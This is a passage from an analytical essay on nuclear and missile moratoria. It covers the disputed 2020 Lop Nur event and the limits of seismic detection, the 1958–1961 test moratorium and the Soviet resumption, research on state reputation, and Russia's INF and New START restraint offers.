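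Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how much monitoring the hawks should need. Four more visits a year to a country as large as the Soviet Union also seem unlikely to have made the difference between safety and danger, although Moscow may have feared that Washington would later ask for more.

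Detection is also of limited use without a response. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that whether a violator gains depends on the political and military consequences of the violation. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, quoted Iklé in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, and in the same speech accused China of secret nuclear testing.

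### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

DiNanno (2026) said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He also said that China's army had used decoupling to hide its activities. He gave no separate yield for the June event, though press accounts sometimes attach the hundreds-of-tonnes figure to it. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

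The cavity used in decoupling keeps much of the shock wave out of the surrounding rock, so the explosion looks smaller to distant seismometers. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which says the largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The report expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, and China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite or other rock. A decoupled test of 400 tonnes there might look like an explosion of 10 to 20 tonnes.

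A state that tries decoupling can't be sure how well it will work. The same report calls the uncertainty about the amount of decoupling a difficult technical challenge. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions well below the official detection limit of 500 tonnes at a site where they have recordings of earlier tests to compare. Liang quotes a 2020 study by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin that puts the limit for such sites at a few tonnes or less.

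Floyd replied on the day of DiNanno's speech that his network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on 22 June 2020, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed that finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement as full proof that the accusation was groundless, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The statement is not full proof, because the network can reliably identify only explosions of 500 tonnes or more and would probably have detected no such event even if China had held a very small test.

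On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. Waldhauser et al. give magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5 for the known underground tests at Lop Nur. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in ground motion, so the weakest of those tests shook the ground roughly fifty times as much as the 2020 event, if the scales are comparable.

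In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, near the test site. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two such jolts, but Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* points out that earthquakes can too.

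NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors seismic events, could not confirm or refute the allegation either. It found a small signal from the region at the same time, and Liang reports that NORSAR thought the balance between two kinds of seismic wave could fit an explosion. But an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one high-quality station has recorded it. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities that the official finding left open: a hidden event was too small for the network to detect, analysts missed one, or there was no event. After Floyd's second statement, the dispute was mainly about what had caused the two tremors.

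*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, also found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation by 17 February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

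The public evidence shows that something small shook the ground near Lop Nur. It makes a large, ordinary underground test at that moment very unlikely, but it cannot show whether the cause was an explosion or an earthquake. Even if it was an explosion, seismic waves alone would not prove that it was nuclear, and nobody could work out its yield without knowing how much a cavity had muffled the blast.

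Two governments can reason correctly from the same recording and still reach different conclusions, because with evidence this weak, much depends on what each believed beforehand. Suppose an explosion is three times as likely as an earthquake to produce a signal like this. A government that had put the chance of a secret test at 50 per cent would raise it to 75 per cent, while one that began at 5 per cent would reach only about 14 per cent.

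Washington may also know more than it has published. DiNanno described the Chinese army's intentions and the planned yields of future tests, neither of which a seismometer could have detected. A government in this position may be reluctant to publish its proof, because disclosing evidence of cheating may make it harder to detect cheating in future. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this dilemma. But outsiders cannot distinguish a government that is protecting a good source from one that has a weak case. China's foreign ministry takes the second view, calling the accusation a "fabrication of pretexts" for the United States to resume its own tests.

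If there was a test, its importance would depend on its size. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and with simple, low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, a state could also work on better implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core. A test that barely started a chain reaction would have fewer uses. So the breaches that are hardest to detect also tend to be the least valuable, though decoupling makes larger tests harder to detect. A rival that feared only the smallest tests would have a lower loss L and could keep its own pause with less trust.

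In the American experiment on detecting decoupled tests, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) says researchers measured ground movement, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled the chemicals and radioactive tracers released. They will use the data to check their models and refine the algorithms that detect explosions. This work may help them interpret the 2020 recordings, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody took at the time.

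Without access to the tunnel where the experiment took place, China and Russia must rely mainly on Washington's word that it was not a nuclear test. The announcement did not state the size of the explosion, and seismic waves do little to distinguish a chemical blast from a nuclear one.

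## Whether the pause will last: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

A state that honestly keeps its pause today may still end it next year, perhaps because its scientists have designed a warhead that they can't finish without a test, or because a crisis makes its leaders want to look strong. How much this would hurt the rival depends largely on how long the rival needs to start testing again. Suppose it needs 12 months to prepare and learns of the other side's plans one month before the first explosion. The other side can then test alone for 11 months. In general,

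lead = R − W,

where R is the rival's restart time and W is the warning it gets. If the warning is longer than the restart time, there is no lead. A state that wants a long lead will therefore prepare in secret.

A rival's restart time also determines how far ahead it has to trust the other side. Suppose the rival sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the other state will resume testing. If the rival could restart within a month, it needs the pause to hold for only a month at a time, and the chance of that is about 99 per cent. If it needs 18 months to restart, the chance that the pause will hold that long is 0.9^1.5, or about 85 per cent. That is just below the trust threshold of 6/7 (about 86 per cent) in the worked example, so the slower rival should carry on testing.

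The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union began a huge series of tests that the United States could not match for months.

### How three governments stopped

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet parliament decreed that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons. Australia's prime minister, Menzies, later pointed out in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. The decree left the Soviet government free to test again if the other nuclear powers kept testing, which they did.

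That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, they concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on a ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). Any further years would depend on a working inspection system and on progress in other arms control.

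The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied in a newspaper interview, which the diplomat Arkadev sent to the United Nations (*Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, 1958). Khrushchev called a one-year pause meaningless because preparing the next series of tests took exactly a year. He also counted more than thirty American explosions in the Pacific since late April and declared the Soviet Union released from its March promise.

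Khrushchev had an obvious interest in belittling the American offer, but his point about time was sound, and it applied equally to his own halt in March. Time magazine reported in 1958 that American experts were certain the Soviets had begun planning their autumn tests before finishing the previous series. The experts inferred this from the 18 months the United States needed to prepare a full-scale test.

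All three nuclear powers tested in September and October. The United States stopped on 31 October, when the talks opened in Geneva, although it had not completed its series. Britain stopped too, but the Soviet Union carried out more tests in early November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said on 7 November that these tests freed the United States from its offer. He nevertheless continued the suspension "for the time being" and hoped the Soviet Union would also stop, which it did.

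The moratorium therefore began with the United States overlooking a breach of its own condition. Time magazine observed that the government had stopped testing mainly on good faith, with no provision for inspection, which made many of its planners uneasy.

### What each side had promised

The three governments never agreed on a common text. Washington and Moscow made separate promises, and changed them as the talks dragged on.

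| Date | Declaring state | Promise | When the promise would lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | Soviet Union | To stop testing | If other nuclear powers went on testing |
| 22 August 1958 | United States | To stop for one year from the start of talks | If the Soviet Union resumed |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | Not to resume testing | Only if the Western powers resumed |
| 29 December 1959 | United States | To announce any resumption in advance | No condition given |

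As the first year ran out, Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months, to the end of 1959. Time reported that he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme. Both agencies complained that the pause was delaying work on compact weapons with less fallout. That autumn, according to Time, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York argued on television that the country should resume testing.

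The Soviet promise of August 1959 is the most important one for judging what happened later. New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* quotes the Soviet government as saying it would be free of its pledge "only in the case of resumption" by the Western powers.

The American position loosened. Negotiators were deadlocked over whether underground tests could be reliably detected, and the Pentagon wanted to resume testing. But Vice President Nixon told officials in December that resuming would be difficult with a summit and a presidential trip to Russia coming up. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced a compromise. The moratorium would expire on 31 December, after which the United States would consider itself free to test but would announce any resumption first. In the meantime, it would continue its weapons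 research and laboratory experiments.

Accounts differ on whether a moratorium was in effect during the next twenty months. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history of the negotiations, none was formally in effect. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an introduction to its published records, describes the United States as adhering to a joint moratorium from 1958 until Kennedy took office in 1961. Both accounts are partly right, because neither country was testing, but Washington had withdrawn its promise not to test and Moscow had not.

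In February 1960 France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear device. The Soviet Union denounced the test as a cover for Western testing. Because France belonged to the Western alliance, Moscow could have claimed that its condition for resuming tests had been met, although a country that had never tested could hardly "resume". Moscow did not test for another eighteen months, so the French explosion seems to have been at most a minor cause of the Soviet decision to resume.

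### The summer of 1961

By spring 1960, the negotiators were close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the summit where the leaders were to settle the remaining questions collapsed.

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 and reopened the talks, but his officials were losing patience. Burr and Montford describe a meeting in May at which many scientists and defence officials felt that the United States had to move forward because it did not know what others would do. The director of the CIA had told Kennedy in April that American intelligence would need luck to detect a small secret Soviet test.

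A crisis over Berlin made things worse. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' rights in West Berlin, and both sides began military preparations. In July a panel of American scientists found no urgent need to test and could not say whether the Soviets were testing secretly. Kennedy decided to prepare for tests that would begin no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but said opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

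The American preparations were under way before the Soviet announcement. The State Department's *List of Documents* includes a memorandum of 8 August in which Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked the AEC for a standby plan. Entries in the department's *August 1961* show that by 18 August officials were writing to each other about a possible announcement that testing would resume.

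Neither side wanted to be the first to resume testing. India, whose opinion mattered to both, had written in July that any state resuming tests would be primarily responsible for the consequences. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, the American ambassador Stevenson (1961) suggested holding India to this statement once the Soviets had acted. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret estimate completed on 7 September, concluded that Soviet leaders had probably expected Washington to resume first that spring and take the blame. By July or August it looked as though the Americans would wait, and Moscow had to decide whether to test without that excuse.

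### The resumption and the American reply

The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume testing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand and that officials had begun drafting a reply. The warning was too short for them to prepare a test. The first Soviet explosion came on 1 September, and American analysts estimated its yield at about 150 kilotons.

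The White House (1961) called the announcement a form of "atomic blackmail". On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and he later asked Stevenson, "What choice did we have?" The first American test took place on 15 September. Kennedy had wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet one, but its yield was only 2.6 kilotons. By then, according to the White House, the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range.

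The Soviet Union carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, with more total explosive power than all previous tests combined, according to the National Academies. The device it exploded on 30 October was the most powerful tested up to then. The National Academies put its yield at 57 megatons, and Burr and Montford put it at 50.

The United States took much longer to resume atmospheric testing. According to a chronology published by ICAAD, a non-profit organisation, Kennedy ordered preparations on 2 November, with the tests initially planned for March. The series began on 25 April 1962 and included about 40 explosions in the Pacific.

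The Soviet Union resumed testing two weeks before the United States did, and nearly eight months before the United States began a comparable series. Eight months is probably longer than the United States needed to prepare, because Kennedy hesitated over atmospheric testing and joined Macmillan in a last appeal to Moscow in April.

The Soviet head start seems to have mattered less than the size of the explosions suggested. The CIA thought it very unlikely that new designs from the tests could become usable weapons within a few months. In December, American and British experts judged that the United States was still ahead overall, although the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. In April 1962, American analysts thought the new Soviet tests were unlikely to produce a breakthrough that would greatly increase Soviet influence. A country with a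 large and varied arsenal could withstand starting several months late, but the delay might have done much more harm to a country with only a few designs or an unexplained fault in its main weapon.

### How long had the Soviets been preparing?

A government can't arrange thirty explosions in two months at short notice. The British Foreign Office said the Russians must have been actively preparing while they were still discussing a treaty in Geneva, according to a statement preserved by Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

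The CIA estimated that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, but that "contingent" preparations at the test sites had by then been under way for many months.

Western governments made both judgements in the first days after the Soviet announcement, and neither rests on published evidence from inside the Soviet programme. The CIA had less reason than the Foreign Office to shape its account for the public, because it wrote in secret. Even so, its dates are estimates, and "many months" could mean that work began in early 1961 or well before. We can therefore be fairly confident that the preparations overlapped with the negotiations, but we do not know whether they began before the promise of August 1959.

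### Deceit, a lapse or a change of mind

Some Western observers thought the Soviets had been deceitful all along. In 1958, Time quoted a correspondent at the United Nations who wrote that students of Soviet diplomacy increasingly believed Moscow had never meant its first halt to last. The events of 1961 seemed to fit this view. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. It resumed testing although the United States and Britain had not, after months of hidden preparation and with about a day's notice.

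These facts show that Moscow broke its promise, but not that it already planned to when it made the promise two years earlier. If the CIA was right that the preparations were contingent and the decision came in late July, Soviet leaders may have meant to keep the promise in 1959 and changed their minds later. Secret tests during the moratorium would be better evidence of early bad faith, but American officials did not know whether there had been any. The length of the pause does not prove that Moscow was sincere either, because a government that always intended to cheat might have needed two years to design devices worth testing.

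A more forgiving interpretation, that the moratorium had lapsed because both sides had kept the right to resume, reasonably describes the American position but not the Soviet one. Eisenhower had let the moratorium expire and promised only to give notice, so an American test in early 1961 would have broken no pledge if Washington had announced it first. The Soviet Union, however, had pledged not to test unless the Western powers did, and an American statement that the United States was free to test did not meet that condition. Moscow would have had a much better case if it had answered Eisenhower by withdrawing its own promise in January 1960.

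The lapse still affected what Moscow could reasonably expect. Soviet leaders could see that the American president had reserved the right to test, that a leading governor wanted him to use it, and that the Pentagon was pressing him to. They had good reason to doubt that the American pause would last, and they would have been right, because Kennedy was preparing to end it.

A third explanation, which Soviet officials gave themselves, is that circumstances had changed. According to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 65332*, an archive catalogue entry, Khrushchev wrote to the philosopher Bertrand Russell in October 1961 that the tests were necessary because NATO was intensifying its military preparations. A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague in September that Moscow was reacting both to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. He counted 70 Soviet tests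 against more than a hundred American ones. Burr and Montford put the American figure closer to 200.

Khrushchev had an obvious motive to blame NATO, but the CIA privately reached a partly similar view. It thought Soviet weapons designers had growing technical reasons to test, above all to develop missile defences, but also to produce larger bombs, lighter small ones, and designs that used less nuclear material. Western firmness over Berlin then added a political reason. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) linked the announcement to Khrushchev's fear that he was losing his chance to extract concessions on the city.

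Berlin can't be the whole explanation. If the site preparations had been going on for many months, they began before the crisis sharpened that summer. Khrushchev's own threats had also helped cause the crisis. Berlin probably explains why he acted in August better than why his military wanted to test. The technical motive was older. In 1958 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, relayed a theory that Moscow had lost interest in a ban because Soviet scientists had learned at Geneva how far behind they were.

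Moscow seems to have broken a promise that still applied because its incentives changed. It may have made the promise sincerely, though we cannot tell from the documents. For a rival, this is more discouraging than simple deceit. If the Soviets had been lying in 1959, Washington might have hoped to detect the lie by demanding a step at the start that an insincere government would refuse to take. But no step in 1959 could have revealed what Khrushchev would want during a crisis two years later.

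### Readiness as insurance

American officials saw the need to stay ready to test long before September 1961. In *Public Announcement of EPG Phase-Down*, written the day after Eisenhower's statement of December 1959, Bankhardt (1959), a naval officer at the AEC, drafted a public explanation of the country's readiness to test. The AEC kept its proving grounds at Eniwetok in the Pacific and in Nevada on standby throughout the moratorium so that the country would not fall behind if the Soviets resumed testing.

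At Eniwetok, the AEC had mothballed equipment to protect it from the salt air and needed about 400 contractors to maintain the site. A new test series there would require a large build-up of people and machinery. In Nevada, some digging had continued because holes and tunnels for underground tests take a long time to make. Testing there could resume within a few months of a decision.

These preparations left the United States readier for some tests than for others. In September 1961 the AEC set off a small underground explosion ten days after Kennedy ordered testing to resume, but the large atmospheric series had to wait until spring. Slow planning may have caused some of the delay. According to an ICAAD chronology, in July and August officials had discussed and listed the cables they would need, but apparently no one told them to act.

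The military made readiness a condition of supporting the next agreement, the 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, backed it only after the administration accepted four safeguards. The government would conduct an extensive programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories vigorous, maintain the means to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. The National Academies consider the chiefs' support an important factor in the Senate's approval of the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

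Officials still saw some value in a pause. In June 1963, less than two years after the Soviet breakout, Kennedy declared a unilateral moratorium on atmospheric tests, to last as long as other states also refrained from them. The safeguards suggest officials had concluded only that the United States should never again need so long to respond. If it could respond faster, it would also need less trust in its rivals to accept a later pause.

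### Why readiness looks like preparation

A state prepares to answer a breach of a moratorium in much the same way as it prepares to commit one, so even preparations that are never used can make a rival suspicious. In 1961 the CIA described the Soviet preparations as contingent, and the AEC had also been digging in Nevada for a contingency. Each government knew the purpose of its own preparations but had to guess the purpose of the other's.

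Officials seem to have found the subject awkward to discuss in public. Bankhardt's cover note mentions an earlier announcement about Eniwetok that the AEC would have released in October 1959 if a General Loper had not objected. The note does not give his reason. A public statement might have deterred the Soviets by showing that they could not gain a long lead, but it might also have let them argue that Washington was preparing to test.

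How suspicious a rival should be of new tunnels at a test site depends on how often honest states dig them too. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other state will keep the pause, then discovers new tunnels. Suppose also that every state planning to break the pause digs them. The rival's estimate should fall only to about 55 per cent if 80 per cent of honest states also dig tunnels as insurance, but to about 13 per cent if only 10 per cent do.

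When every state stays ready to test, a rival has little reason to panic when it sees a tunnel, but it also loses a useful warning that testing may resume. An honest state could preserve some of that warning by staying ready in a way that takes longer to act on. To a Soviet observer, the mothballed site at Eniwetok was less alarming than new tunnels in Nevada would have been, because nobody could start a test series there without first shipping in people and equipment. That delay also made the site less useful to the United States if the moratorium collapsed.

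A government that chooses to be slower to resume testing takes a risk if its rival does not. If one side can test within two weeks and the other needs a year, the faster side can gain a lead of almost a year. If both can test within two weeks, the lead can be no more than two weeks, so breaking the pause brings less advantage, even though the preparations make it look more likely. A government that suspects its rival of staying ready therefore has good reason to do the same, even if it wants the pause to last.

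## How past breaches and withdrawals affect belief

A government may be wary of a moratorium declared by a rival that has broken earlier promises. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, for instance, the American military would support a partial test ban only with safeguards. But political scientists disagree about how much governments judge rivals by their records, and some archival studies suggest that they do so surprisingly little.

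### The dispute over reputation

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies, based on the actor's past behavior. Most research concerns reputations for resolve, which are beliefs about how willing a state is to risk war for what it wants. Schelling and other Cold War strategists argued that if the United States backed down in one dispute, the Soviet Union would expect it to back down in others.

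In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Press used American and British archives to test whether a state's past behaviour affects how credible its threats are. He studied how officials judged Soviet threats during the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Moscow repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If reputation mattered, its threats should have become less credible, but they became more credible. Press concludes that officials judged the threats by the current balance of power and by how much Moscow had at stake, rather than by past Soviet behaviour. These officials still worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

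Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, finds that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments seems to have made little difference.

In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer compared the predictions of deterrence theory and social psychology in three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. He argues that people tend to explain a rival's unwelcome behaviour by its character and its welcome behaviour by circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponent welcomes this and so assumes that the situation forced it to. The rival therefore doesn't acquire a reputation for weakness, though one that stands firm may acquire a reputation for resolve.

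Mercer later added the Korean War to his evidence. In a 2013 article quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013), he says that US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain in 1950 that America's credibility was at stake. Mercer found that leaders' worries about credibility were often mistaken.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply that these critics looked for reputation at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the rival's record to estimate how much the rival cares about the issue. They may then talk only about its interests, even though they learned about those interests from its past conduct.

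One example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred negotiation to force in colonial disputes since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia, and concluded that Britain would not fight for the islands. But the Argentines discussed this record before the invasion, so a historian who studied only the crisis that followed would find no direct evidence that Britain's record mattered.

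Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether states that back down face more challenges afterwards, using data on 2,332 military confrontations, from threats to wars, between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to be challenged again as one that had not yielded for ten years. A state with no victory in ten years was 50 per cent more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before.

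Other countries also seemed to learn from seeing a state yield. When the researchers left out the opponent to which the state had yielded, yielding still raised the risk of a challenge by about 60 per cent, down from over 100 per cent with that opponent included. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that could be due to chance.

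A state may yield because it is weak, and the same weakness may invite the next challenge. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for differences in national power and in how often states get into disputes, and their result also holds when they compare the same pair of countries at different times. But these checks could still miss a temporary weakness, such as a divided government. In a critical reply in War on the Rocks, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain accepts that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denies that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another.

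The two sides are closer than they appear, because the officials Press studied may have based their views of Soviet interests partly on earlier Soviet conduct. That would not explain why Soviet threats became more credible while Moscow kept backing down, unless growing Soviet power outweighed that record. A review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), describes recent books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, but argues that researchers pay too much attention to resolve.

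### From threats to promises

A moratorium is a promise of restraint, but most of the evidence on reputation concerns threats to fight. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish a reputation for resolve from a reputation for doing what one says and from a reputation for keeping treaties. A state can have one without the others. If it fights hard for whatever it wants, its rivals may believe its threats and, for the same reason, doubt that it will hold back when a promise becomes inconvenient.

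There is some evidence that governments which keep promises benefit later. In an article for general readers in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that states which honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. They also mention evidence that reputation matters for governments that borrow money. But allies and lenders can avoid an unreliable government by dealing with another one, which a rival can't do.

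If Press is right and his argument also applies to promises, a rival would mainly ask whether the declaring state still benefits from the pause and whether it could gain from ending it. Power makes a state's threats more believable because it can more easily carry them out, but it would make the state's promises less believable because a strong state may also find it easier to break them and withstand the response. Old breaches would matter little unless they helped the rival judge these incentives.

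Mercer's theory would be more discouraging for a state that wants to build trust. Its rival would welcome a kept moratorium and so attribute it to circumstances, perhaps a shortage of money or the lack of a new weapon to test. It would attribute a breach to bad character. Years of restraint could then earn little trust, and one violation could destroy much of it. Mercer did not test this, and his cases were about threats of war.

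Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that a breach should count most against a similar promise. Cheating on a missile treaty, for example, would damage the credibility of a missile moratorium more than that of a pledge about fishing rights. The two researchers also expect old behaviour to matter less as circumstances change, so their main measure of reputation shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year. They assumed this rate, so it does not show how quickly governments forget.

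A past breach should lower a rival's trust less if sincere governments might also have committed it. Suppose the rival would otherwise see a 60 per cent chance that the declaring state is sincere, and that 60 per cent of insincere governments would have broken the earlier promise in the same circumstances, compared with 20 per cent of sincere ones. The breach should then reduce the rival's estimate to about 33 per cent. But if the pressure was so strong that half of sincere governments would have broken the promise too, the estimate should fall only to about 56 per cent.

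American experts disagree about Moscow's record. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that decades of cheating, along with Russia's nuclear build-up and threats, show that Moscow has no interest in mutual restraint. A new promise therefore does little to change his mind.

In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) think past cheating is less of an obstacle. In the late 1970s and 1980s, they write, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It also violated SALT II, a later agreement on long-range weapons, by developing a new missile and encrypting missile-test data. Many Americans wanted to settle these violations before negotiating anything new, but Washington concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, two years before the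 two sides addressed the violations.

Egel and Vaynman argue that states can negotiate without trusting each other to comply, as long as each thinks the other sees some benefit in cooperating. Their historical evidence is convincing for treaties but less so for moratoria. By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders had become more willing to accept intrusive verification, so the United States did not have to rely on their record alone. A moratorium without inspections gives a rival much less evidence of compliance, so the rival has more reason to consider whether earlier commitments were kept.

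### Russia's missile moratorium of 2019

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of violating it by developing and deploying the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia denied this and maintained that the treaty allowed the missile's range.

In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile and invited foreign representatives to discuss it with senior officials. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile expert who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, writes that Washington and most NATO capitals seemingly ignored the event. He considers the display a sign that Russia was ready to work on verification. But the dispute was about the missile's range, which visitors couldn't determine by looking at it on the ground.

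The United States formally announced on 1 February that it would leave the treaty. The next day Putin said that if Russia developed "weapons of this kind", it would not deploy them in Europe or elsewhere until American ones appeared in the same regions. In September he explained the offer in letters to the leaders of several dozen states and the heads of NATO and the European Union. He said he was open to discussing how to verify that selected regions contained no such missiles.

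NATO rejected Putin's offer as not credible because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. His phrase "if we develop" made this disagreement hard to avoid, because it implied that Russia did not yet have any missiles of the banned kind. If NATO was right, the promise was misleading from the start, and a mutual pause would have left Russia with such missiles deployed and NATO with none. Accepting the offer as worded might also have looked like accepting that the 9M729 was legal.

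If Moscow was telling the truth, it had no banned missiles, would not deploy any first, and was willing to discuss checks. That would have been a fairly generous offer, and Moscow could reasonably have felt that NATO was using an unproven charge to avoid limits on its own future missiles.

In October 2020, Putin addressed the disputed missile more directly, saying that Russia had not deployed it in the European part of the country. He repeated the moratorium and offered mutual inspections. The inspections improved the offer because inspectors could have looked for launchers in a defined area. But the launchers are mobile, so a base found empty one week could have held launchers the next. Missiles east of the Urals would also still have worried Asian countries, and Russia could have moved them within range of Europe.

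According to Stefanovich, the United States expressed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Meanwhile, the US Army was developing and testing missiles of its own in these ranges and had sent some abroad temporarily. In November 2024, Cleobury reported that Russia had warned that it would revoke its moratorium if the United States went ahead with plans to deploy such missiles in Europe and Asia. Russia announced the end of the moratorium on 4 August 2025.

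Moscow could therefore say it had ended a conditional promise because the other side no longer met the condition. But the two governments had never agreed whether a temporary deployment counted. A country that sends a missile for an exercise and withdraws it a few months later might consider the deployment harmless, while a country within range might see it as a rehearsal.

Stefanovich thinks the pledge did some good even though it failed. He argues that Russia did not deploy missiles of these ranges on any meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, and that this helped slow the arms race in Europe. His account depends on rejecting or discounting the American charge that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. He acknowledges that Russia may instead have lacked the technical and industrial capacity to build more.

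Events after August 2025 don't settle whether Russia had observed its moratorium. By the end of October, Ukraine was saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at it, according to a Reuters report that Stefanovich cites. If so, Russia probably had some of these missiles before the moratorium ended, since three months is a short time to begin producing a cruise missile. In that case, it had either not deployed them, as Stefanovich's argument requires, or deployed them secretly, as NATO said.

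The Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, points more towards a lack of capacity. Russia fired one at Dnipro in Ukraine in November 2024, while the moratorium was still in force. Stefanovich regards this as a combat test, not a deployment, and dates the first deployment to December 2025, in Belarus. The pause on this weapon may have lasted roughly as long as Russia needed to get it ready.

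Cleobury suggests that the Oreshnik missile strike on Dnipro might not have happened if Washington had agreed to a moratorium on developing such missiles. But Putin's 2019 promise covered only deployment, and both countries kept developing missiles while it lasted. A broader ban might have delayed the Oreshnik, but it would have been harder to verify because engineers can do much of the early work indoors.

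### The offer to keep the New START limits

In September 2025, shortly after Russia abandoned its missile moratorium, Putin made another offer of restraint. He proposed keeping to the limits of New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, for one year after it was due to expire in February 2026.

President Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea. But the United States had made no matching pledge by the time the treaty expired, and Trump then said he would prefer a new and better treaty. Stefanovich also mentions many calls in Washington to reconsider the limits because of China's growing arsenal. An American official could believe that Russia would keep its promise and still not want to match it, since China had promised nothing.

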